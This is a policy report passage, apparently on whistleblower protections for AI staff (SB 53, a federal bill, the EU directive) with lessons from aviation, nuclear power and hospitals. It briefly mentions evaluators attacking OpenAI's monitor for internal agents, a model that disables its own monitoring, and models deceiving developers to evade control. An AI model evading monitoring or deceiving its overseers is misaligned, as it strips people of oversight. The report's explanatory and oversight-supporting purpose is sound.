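OpenAI's trial with embedded evaluators, which METR reported on 22 October 2026, was much smaller than Anthropic's arrangement. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic that spring and also found several.

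The redactions that METR reported in this case are easier to justify than most, because an attacker could exploit a published flaw in a monitoring system before the company repaired it. Once OpenAI has fixed the flaws, that reason no longer applies, and the company could release the missing findings or let METR confirm the fixes.

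## Whistleblower law for AI staff: California, Congress and the European Union

A company can't withdraw a statute the way it can withdraw an evaluator's invitation or rewrite its reporting policy. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has protected some AI staff who warn of catastrophic risks. A federal bill would protect more people, but Congress had not passed it by the start of December. In the European Union, a 2019 whistleblowing directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

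California has two columns in this table because SB 53 adds to an older statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which applies to every industry.

| | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current and former workers, contractors and their staff, job applicants, volunteers and others |
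| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's safety duties | A violation of any law or regulation | A breach of federal law related to AI, a security weakness, or a failure to respond appropriately to a serious danger | A breach of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
| Who may receive the report | State attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Attorney General, regulators, police, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer, national authorities or EU bodies, and in some cases the public |
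| What the company must provide | Notice of these rights and, at large developers, an anonymous channel | A posted notice with the state hotline's number | No reporting channel | A confidential channel, if it has 50 or more workers |
| What a victim of retaliation can win | Damages, legal fees and a court order to stop the retaliation | Damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Their job back, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Temporary court orders and full compensation under national law |

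### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 gives its strongest protections to "covered employees", who are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that hurts someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

Ines, the tester in the invented case, would almost certainly qualify because her job is to look for this kind of behaviour, but many of her colleagues couldn't be sure that they would. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the theft of model weights can also be a critical safety incident, so a broad reading could cover everyone with some responsibility for information security. A narrow reading could cover only the safety team, or only its specialists in catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks that most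 employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

Restricting the protection to these people should produce better-informed reports, but other employees also notice problems. For example, an engineer who maintains the logging software may be the first to see that it keeps switching off.

Employees may also be unsure whether the law applies to their employer. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and companies seldom publish how many they used. In January 2026 LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the threshold. The number has probably grown since, because companies keep training larger models.

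### More than 50 casualties

A covered employee may report a danger only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of these ways:

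- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- committing a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The casualty figure refers to how many people the incident could harm, not to the expected toll. Suppose Ines sees a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill 1,000 people, an expected toll of 10 deaths. Her report could qualify if a court considers 1% a material risk. If she were nearly certain that a model would kill 40 people and injure nobody else, her report would not qualify, even though the expected toll would be about four times as high.

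LawAI worries that the threshold will deter people, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new technology that precisely. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person. SB 53 requires only "reasonable cause to believe", so Ines could be wrong and still keep her protection. But a lawyer advising her would ask why nine odd runs gave her reason to expect 51 casualties.

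The definition excludes some very large harms. A model might contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and in different ways without ever causing a single qualifying incident. The law also doesn't cover a cyberattack that a human directs, however destructive. While SB 53 was in draft, LawAI gave the example of a model that provides extremely effective guidance on conventional explosives for terrorist attacks, which the final text doesn't cover either.

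### The anonymous channel and the remedies

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must give whoever files a report monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. These terms are stronger than those OpenAI published in January 2026, under which the company "may" tell a board committee about serious allegations. With such a channel in 2023, an OpenAI executive could have reported a skipped safety review to the directors without going through Altman.

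LawAI points out that the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an employee who reports through the channel, which is easier when only a few people may use it. The company could also put its own lawyers in charge of the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but must have reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. The company could therefore identify and fire someone who reported an honest but poorly supported concern, and she would have no claim under SB 53.

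Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, by posting a notice at work or by sending one each year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with recognising that staff need these reminders and a secure way to report.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. As in *Lawson v. PPG*, she has to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. She can also ask for an order that stops the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. Such an order could be especially valuable to foreign staff, who may lose their right to stay in the country before a trial begins.

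The fines for retaliation are small. LawAI puts the maximum state penalty at $10,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten minutes. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for breaking its transparency rules. Individual supervisors are not liable for retaliation under the older law, section 1102.5, according to a ruling listed in Proskauer's *November 2026 California Employment Law Notes* (2026).

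It is also unclear what the state would do with a warning. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and LawAI says no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Ines could therefore make a fully protected report and see nothing happen. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year, which should give outsiders a first indication of how many people use the law.

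### What legislators changed before passing SB 53

Critics particularly object to changes that legislators made late in the process. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, these included removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another change kept companies' assessments of the risks from their internal models out of public view, and companies now send confidential summaries to a state office instead.

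Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, tried to find out who had asked for the changes. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press just after it passed that he couldn't recall the details. His spokesperson later declined to name the people involved. The legislature's files contain letters from opponents who strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions, but no record of who persuaded Wiener.

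The whistleblower provisions also became stronger between the early draft that LawAI analysed and the final law. The threshold fell from more than 100 casualties to more than 50. The draft prohibited policies that prevent whistleblowing but didn't mention contracts, so a company might have silenced an employee with an individual non-disclosure agreement. The final law covers contracts too. The exclusion of contractors is still a serious loss, because LawAI says frontier developers often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

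### How section 1102.5 fills some of the gaps

SB 53 created new legal duties for developers, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of them. So an engineer who isn't a "covered employee" can safely report that the company has broken SB 53 if she has reasonable cause to believe it, even though she can't safely report a danger.

The duty of a large developer to follow its own published safety framework may be the most useful of these. Breaching the framework used to be lawful, but the attorney general can now seek a penalty for it. The framework must also cover risks from internal models that get round oversight. If Ines's employer had promised in its framework not to widen the access of any model that disables its monitoring, her manager's plan would be a violation that anyone on the staff could report. But the company wrote the framework and can change it, as long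 as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A developer also may not make materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk, unless it does so reasonably and in good faith. LawAI says this allows employees, for the first time, to correct their employer's claims about its safety framework, but only by reporting them to the authorities, not to a journalist.

The older law, Section 1102.5, also protects people whose job is to report problems. Ganz and Koch warn that employers may argue that a safety researcher who raises a concern is only doing her job and so isn't a whistleblower. Section 1102.5 expressly rules out this argument. SB 53's section lacks the same wording, although nearly everyone it covers is paid to find risks.

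The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were probably covered employees under SB 53. But the law protects only reports made to certain people, and Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, wasn't one of them. Mikita Balesni's talks with a senior executive fit the law better, provided a court accepted that he was reporting a specific danger or a violation. No judge had considered the question by the end of October, as there was no known lawsuit.

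### The federal bill

No general federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railway safety and food. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, proposed one for AI in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), has a companion in the House of Representatives.

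The Senate bill before the U.S. Congress would protect current employees, former employees and independent contractors. They could report a breach of federal law connected with AI or a weakness that might let outsiders steal the technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about poor cybersecurity seems to fit the second category. They could also report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger wouldn't have to take a particular form or meet a casualty threshold.

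The bill's words about an appropriate response could cause trouble for whistleblowers. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), from two groups that favour the bill (AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment), argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. If Ines's employer had sent staff a reminder about monitoring, it could claim to have responded appropriately, and courts might need years to settle what counts as an appropriate response.

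Employees could not sign these rights away, and an employer could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a protected report or use an arbitration clause to keep the dispute out of court. Had the law existed in 2024, people who signed OpenAI's exit papers could still have reported a serious danger to Congress, though they could not have safely criticised the company in a newspaper.

Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary had not decided the case within 180 days. According to Gitau and colleagues, they would usually have six years from the retaliation to complain, or three years from discovering the important facts if that came later, up to a limit of ten years. The burden of proof would be similar to California's.

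In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip most of its usual steps if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

Supporters could reintroduce the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Republicans will no longer decide which bills move forward. The bill's original sponsors came equally from both parties, which should help, but it had the same sponsors for the past year and a half and did not pass.

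### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU directive protects a wider group of people than either American text. It covers contractors, people who work for a contractor or supplier, shareholders, board members and unpaid trainees. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of someone else's report. SB 53 leaves out family members, which LawAI regrets because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

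The EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law, not dangers in general. But it counts technically lawful conduct as a breach if that conduct defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks such as those to public health or safety. A worker who believes that a model's safeguards are inadequate may therefore have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Such grounds are less likely for a research-only model, which the Act excludes.

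Whistleblowers may report to their employer or directly to the authorities. The European AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool lets people report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Ganz and Koch, who advised the office on the tool, describe it as the first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. For the tool's first eight months, though, a person who reported only a breach of the AI Act could not count on the directive's protection.

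The directive also protects whistleblowers who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects public disclosure. Ganz and Koch also praise the directive's deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to provide feedback.

Under the EU directive, if a whistleblower suffers harm after reporting, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. The amount of compensation depends on the country, because each member state writes the directive into its own law. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but if her employer fired her for it, she would probably have to rely on American law.

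### Two workers under the three systems

Suppose Omar is a self-employed tester on a six-month contract with a large developer, and Lena is an engineer there who maintains its payment systems. Both learn that the company's newest model, with some coaxing, gives effective help with making a dangerous virus, and they think the safeguards are inadequate. The company has followed its safety framework and made no false statements, so it has broken no law. Omar tells the attorney general and Lena tells her department head. The company then ends Omar's contract and fires Lena.

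| | Omar, contract tester | Lena, engineer outside the risk team |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No protection, because he isn't an employee | Probably none, because managing these risks isn't her job |
| California, section 1102.5 | No protection, for the same reason | None, because she is reporting a danger and not a violation |
| Federal bill, if enacted | Protection, if the danger is substantial and specific and the company failed to respond appropriately | The same |
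| EU directive, if they work in the EU | Protection only if he reasonably believes that the safeguards fall short of the AI Act | The same |

Small changes to the facts would alter these results. If Lena worked on the risk team, SB 53 would probably protect her, since a virus could easily harm more than 50 people. If the company had publicly claimed that its model refuses all such requests, she could report that claim as misleading and rely on section 1102.5.

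Omar could argue that he was really an employee. LawAI thinks this argument might work for contractors who spend years working full-time for one company, but Omar's case is weaker because he worked there for only six months. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But weak safeguards aren't an incident until something goes wrong, and the law wouldn't stop the company from ending his contract.

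If Omar tested the same model for an outside evaluation organisation instead, he could lose the federal protection as well, because he would be neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. METR's staff inside Anthropic are in a similar position. The EU directive would be more likely to cover Omar because it includes people who work for contractors.

### The amendments AIWI and its partners propose

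To close this gap, Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under that act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later added subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the act also protects employees of a publicly traded company's contractors.

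Gitau and colleagues would also remove the phrase about an appropriate response and extend the bill to state AI laws. Currently, an engineer who reports a breach of SB 53 has to rely on California law for protection. Their version of the bill would also protect people who refuse an unlawful order or help a colleague make a report. It would ban contracts that discourage reporting, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does, whereas the current text only makes them unenforceable.

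Several other proposals concern how much employers would have to pay for retaliation. The bill provides double back pay but doesn't mention equity, and courts disagree about whether unvested shares count. For example, an engineer might earn $250,000 in salary and $300,000 in equity a year, and win her case after 18 months without work. Double back pay would be $750,000 on her salary alone, or $1.65 million with equity included. Without clear wording, she couldn't know which figure to expect when deciding whether to report.

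Companies that retaliate would face fines of up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, or 5,000 times California's. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had reported a serious danger. Gitau and colleagues expect the threat of prison to deter managers, and they expect prosecutions to be rare. Managers might then be afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever complained, including people who deserved to be dismissed.

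The proposed bill would also have courts presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. California already has such a presumption under a separate statute, SB 497. Foreign staff could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable during the case. The bill would also protect public disclosure of unclassified information if official channels had failed or seemed futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious.

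### Secrets, bad faith and overlapping laws

The public-disclosure proposal is the hardest to reconcile with trade secrets. SB 53 limits the risk of exposing them by naming a few recipients and exempting employees' reports from public records requests. The attorney general must also consider trade secrets and security before sharing a report with other parts of government. The federal bill would let employees report to any member of Congress, and the 535 offices vary in their experience of protecting technical secrets. Congress could adopt LawAI's idea of a designated office for only the most sensitive material, such as model weights.

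A law against retaliation may not protect an employee from a trade secret lawsuit, because the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Ganz and Koch therefore want whistleblower laws to grant immunity for every protected disclosure.

An employer might also worry that an engineer who expects to be dismissed for poor work will report a vague danger in bad faith and then claim that the dismissal was retaliation. The 90-day presumption would make this more tempting. But the engineer would need a reasonable belief in the danger, and a company with months of poor reviews on file could rebut the presumption. The EU directive goes further by requiring member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information.

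Ganz and Koch argue that a whistleblower's motive shouldn't matter. An employee who hates her manager may still be right about the model, and a court that examined her motives would give employers a reason to investigate critics' private lives. Whether she had reasonable grounds is easier to judge and more relevant to public safety.

Some of the new protection would also duplicate existing law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that Sarbanes-Oxley may protect AI staff at listed companies if their report concerns securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules. Section 1102.5 already protects employees in California. More laws mean more deadlines and agencies, and an employee who chooses the wrong law or agency could lose a good claim. But the existing laws don't help Omar or an engineer in a state with weaker rules, and they have the most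 to gain from a federal law.

### Federal proposals that could displace state rules

Grassley's bill would add to state protections, but other federal proposals could remove some of them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order doesn't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 still took effect in January 2026.

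In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026). One section would protect AI whistleblowers, and another would replace state laws on how companies develop models. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the second section could override three state laws on frontier developers, but the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft would not override California's or Illinois's AI laws.

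Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills, and in July they introduced the one on catastrophic risks, the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Trahan's office as saying the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lau, Frame and colleagues report that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state AI laws less strict than its own rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Like Grassley's bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

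Section 1102.5 would probably survive even a broad federal AI law, because it applies to every industry, not just AI. It also covers violations of federal law, so Lena could report a breach of new federal safety duties just as she can now report a breach of SB 53. Ines has more to lose, because her right to report a catastrophic danger when no law is broken comes from SB 53 alone. If Congress overrode that part without replacing it, she would again need to find a violation before she could safely report the danger.

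## Aviation, nuclear power and hospitals: how other industries get errors reported

Whistleblower laws mainly help people whose employers have punished them for giving a warning. Most safety reports in other industries are more routine, such as a pilot admitting to misreading a chart or a nurse recording that a patient got the wrong dose. When David Robinson left OpenAI, he urged AI companies to learn from nuclear plants and airports. Nuclear power, aviation and hospitals have all spent decades trying to collect such reports, and all three have had disasters that staff had foreseen.

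### How NASA collects pilots' mistakes

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

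The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded with a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to avoid it because the FAA can fine them or suspend their licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from a pilots' association, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

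Suppose a pilot mishears a number and climbs 400 feet above her assigned altitude. She reports it on a form with a strip at the top for her name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, drawn from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen the report within five working days, and one may phone her to clarify something. NASA then returns the strip to her as a receipt, deletes anything that could identify her and destroys the original. The most useful reports go into a public database. If a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA alerts the organisation responsible.

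The pilot also gets limited immunity. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency promises not to ask NASA for reports that would identify anyone, or to use the reports in enforcement. It may still learn about her climb from another source, such as radar, and find that she broke a rule. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence if:

- she broke the rule by accident;
- the event involved no crime or accident and didn't show that she was unqualified to fly;
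- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- she sent her report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The returned strip is her proof that she met the deadline.

ASRS's promise of confidentiality does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA leaves the names in when it forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. ASRS is therefore a poor route for a mechanic who wants to report that his airline forges maintenance records. He would need the protection of a whistleblower law. ASRS is designed for honest mistakes and hazards, which people may hide out of embarrassment or fear.

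### What the reports led to

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though it received only 8,846 in February 2026. In total, it has received more than 2.3 million reports and sent over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

Many of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for pavement in use. The FAA corrected a mismatch between two charts near Chicago. Other changes affected the whole industry. ASRS contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of a flight. It also contributed to the early development of the system that warns pilots of a possible collision.

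NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS reports have prevented. Flying has become much safer since ASRS began in 1976, but aircraft, training and radar have also improved. The best evidence for ASRS is narrower: people keep using it voluntarily, the FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality, and some alerts lead to identifiable repairs.

NASA can't order any of those repairs. It passes on a warning, and the airport, airline or FAA decides what to do with it.

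### Sixty-seven deaths beside a known hotspot

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) gave Congress the NTSB's analysis, which shows how much information the authorities already had.

Between January 2011 and August 2023, the FAA received 520 reports related to the airport through a separate confidential programme for air traffic staff. After a 2013 near miss in the same area as the later collision, a group of controllers proposed moving or closing that stretch of the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. The controllers also asked it to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, and it refused because its specifications used that term for places on the ground.

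An automatic FAA system also generated 874 reports of potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same years. The reviewers relied on their own judgement, which differed from person to person. Homendy noted that the industry had no standard measure of when two aircraft were "too close", so it was hard to compare airports or see whether things were getting worse. The NTSB asked the FAA to write an objective definition.

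"The data was there," she told reporters, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026).

Fear explains only part of this failure. Some FAA air traffic staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one safety specialist wouldn't speak until her retirement was final. But controllers at the airport said they felt comfortable filing reports, which is consistent with the 520 reports. Army pilots also felt free to raise concerns with their superiors, yet the helicopter crew's brigade had received no formal hazard reports from its pilots in the year before the crash.

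The NTSB didn't learn why. Homendy cited research in which pilots blamed the effort of filing a report, worry about the consequences and doubt that anything would change. That doubt was also a major reason for the US federal employees surveyed in 1981. The Army pilots may also not have known about some incidents. Helicopters often set off collision alarms in airliners near the airport, but the FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter operators. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

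FAA officials acknowledged at a hearing that they had missed the signs. The agency has since removed that stretch of the route and announced a single safety management system for all its divisions.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down. Most pilots had not known that MCAS existed.

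According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, a congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator. He described the condition as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't share the simulator result with the FAA, its customers or their pilots. It also failed to disclose that a standard warning about disagreement between the sensors did not work on about 80% of the fleet, according to Business Jet Traveler.

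The investigators called Boeing's failure to share the simulator result "inconceivable and inexcusable", though they conceded that it had no duty to share it. Boeing could therefore have complied with every disclosure rule on this point and still lacked candour. The investigators concluded that the law should require such disclosures.

The report, produced by the committee's Democratic majority, also found that Boeing had inadequately addressed or dismissed internal concerns about MCAS, according to AirInsight (2020). Separately, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, urged the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 to halt production because tired, rushed workers were making mistakes. Boeing continued production. The company has called any link between his concerns and the crashes unfounded, and official explanations of the crashes centre on MCAS, not on the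 factory.

The FAA lets some of Boeing's own employees check designs on its behalf. In an internal survey in 2016, two years before the first crash, 39% of these representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to The New Daily (2020). That figure doesn't show how often the pressure changed a decision, and engineers may differ on what counts as undue pressure, but it was still a clear reason to investigate. The FAA sent Boeing letters about possible pressure on these employees in June 2019 and March 2020, after both crashes, according to Claims Journal (2020).

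Boeing's representatives were in a weaker position than METR's staff inside Anthropic because they worked for the company they were checking, and its managers influenced their pay and careers.

### What an expert panel found at Boeing in 2024

A law Congress passed in response to the crashes required independent experts to review Boeing's safety culture. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, examined seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* sets out their 27 findings.

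The panel found that managers who decided employees' pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports from their reporting chain, which made some employees hesitate to report for fear of retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit containing its FAA representatives to make interference harder, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used for furloughs. Some representatives said that after they raised concerns about interference, their superiors treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for.

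Boeing set up a reporting system called Speak Up in 2019. Employees distrusted its promise of anonymity, and many didn't know which of the company's several reporting systems to use. They preferred to tell their managers. That may work well when the manager is good, but the panel couldn't verify that anyone recorded these concerns or followed them up. Employees who did file a report didn't always learn the outcome.

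The panel relied mainly on interviews, so it couldn't say what share of Boeing's staff were afraid. Its criticism of the procedures doesn't depend on that share, because Boeing's own rules set out who would investigate whom. OpenAI's practice of sending investigators' findings to managers has a similar weakness.

Boeing said it had taken important steps but had "more work to do" (ABC 17 News, *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*). In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

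The panel observed that in 2022 product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus Boeing calculated for its executives. That would be about $40,000 of a $1 million bonus.

### Nuclear power and the right to raise a concern

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's reactors and can shut them down. Section 50.7 of its regulations forbids plant owners and their contractors from punishing workers for raising safety concerns with the company or the NRC. It also protects workers who refuse to do something unlawful, provided they have told the employer why it is unlawful. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine or the loss of its licence. Workers seek compensation separately, through the Department of Labor.

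Section 50.7 also bans any agreement that would discourage a worker from taking concerns to the NRC. A plant owner who used exit agreements like OpenAI's to discourage such reports would risk action from the agency that licenses the plant.

A ban on retaliation doesn't make workers willing to speak up, so in 1996 the NRC also described the workplace it expects, which it calls a safety-conscious work environment. In such a workplace, managers encourage workers to raise concerns, review those concerns promptly, prioritize them by their importance to safety, and tell the worker the outcome. This policy isn't binding, but the NRC can act on a chilling effect without first proving that a manager retaliated against anyone. In 2016 it wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority because control-room operators at the Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise concerns, and required the company to explain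 how it would fix this.

### Davis-Besse

Section 50.7 had been in force for about twenty years when, in March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding back the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole.

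There had been signs of the problem for years. In the 1990s, engineers proposed cutting larger openings around the lid so that workers could inspect and clean it properly, but managers repeatedly postponed the job. Filters in the reactor building kept clogging with rust. During a shutdown in 2000, workers photographed rust-red deposits running down from the lid, and the plant kept the pictures in its records. The company restarted the reactor without cleaning off all the deposits.

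In August 2001 the NRC asked plants of this type for information about cracked nozzles, and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until its planned shutdown in spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise date in mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to save FirstEnergy money. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion.

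Many people saw parts of the problem, wrote some of them down and came to treat them as normal. Legal protection did little because this was the main failure, rather than managers silencing one determined whistleblower. In its own investigation, FirstEnergy blamed a focus on production and on doing the minimum the rules required.

Company employees also made false statements to the NRC about past inspections. The company admitted this in 2006 and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer who had worked on the lid, said FirstEnergy dismissed him for raising safety concerns. A jury convicted him in 2008 of misleading the NRC about the lid's condition, though his supporters considered him a scapegoat. His case shows how hard it can be to tell whistleblowers from culprits in a failing organisation.

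The plant stayed shut for two years. Before it restarted in 2004, the NRC ordered annual outside assessments for five years, covering among other things whether staff felt free to raise concerns. It also ordered stricter inspections of reactor lids across the industry, and in 2006 it began to consider safety culture more explicitly in its routine oversight of all plants. These changes addressed the physical fault as well as people's silence about it, whereas more protection for whistleblowers would not have got the lid cleaned.

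### Mid Staffordshire and the duty of candour

Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital in England went without water, food or pain relief, and some lay for hours in soiled bedding. Robert Francis, a barrister, led a public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, which ran the hospital. In his 2013 report, he found that the trust's board had not listened enough to patients and staff, and had concentrated on finances and national targets. He made 290 recommendations.

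Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, filed around a hundred reports through the hospital's reporting system, but managers did not act on them. She told the inquiry that senior nurses had instructed staff to falsify waiting times so that the hospital would appear to meet the four-hour target. Colleagues threatened her, and she became too afraid to walk to her car alone after a shift.

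England introduced a statutory duty of candour for NHS bodies in November 2014 and extended it to other healthcare providers the next year. It applies after an unintended or unexpected incident that causes at least moderate harm. For NHS bodies, it also applies if the incident could have caused such harm. As soon as reasonably practicable, the provider must tell the patient or their family in person, give a true account of everything it knows so far, say what it will investigate next and apologise. It must then provide a written account. An apology alone is not an admission of legal liability, so providers have one less reason to stay silent.

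The duty requires a hospital to report what it knows and admit what it doesn't. This answers the argument, which OpenAI made in Australia, that a company needs more facts before it tells anyone. A similar rule covering break-ins by AI agents would have shortened several of the disclosure delays of 2026.

The regulator can prosecute a provider for breaking the duty, but the fines are small. In the first such prosecution, in 2020, a court ordered the Plymouth hospital trust to pay about £12,600, most of it legal costs. Francis had also wanted a legal duty of candour on individual health workers, with criminal penalties for obstruction, but the government left individual candour to professional codes.

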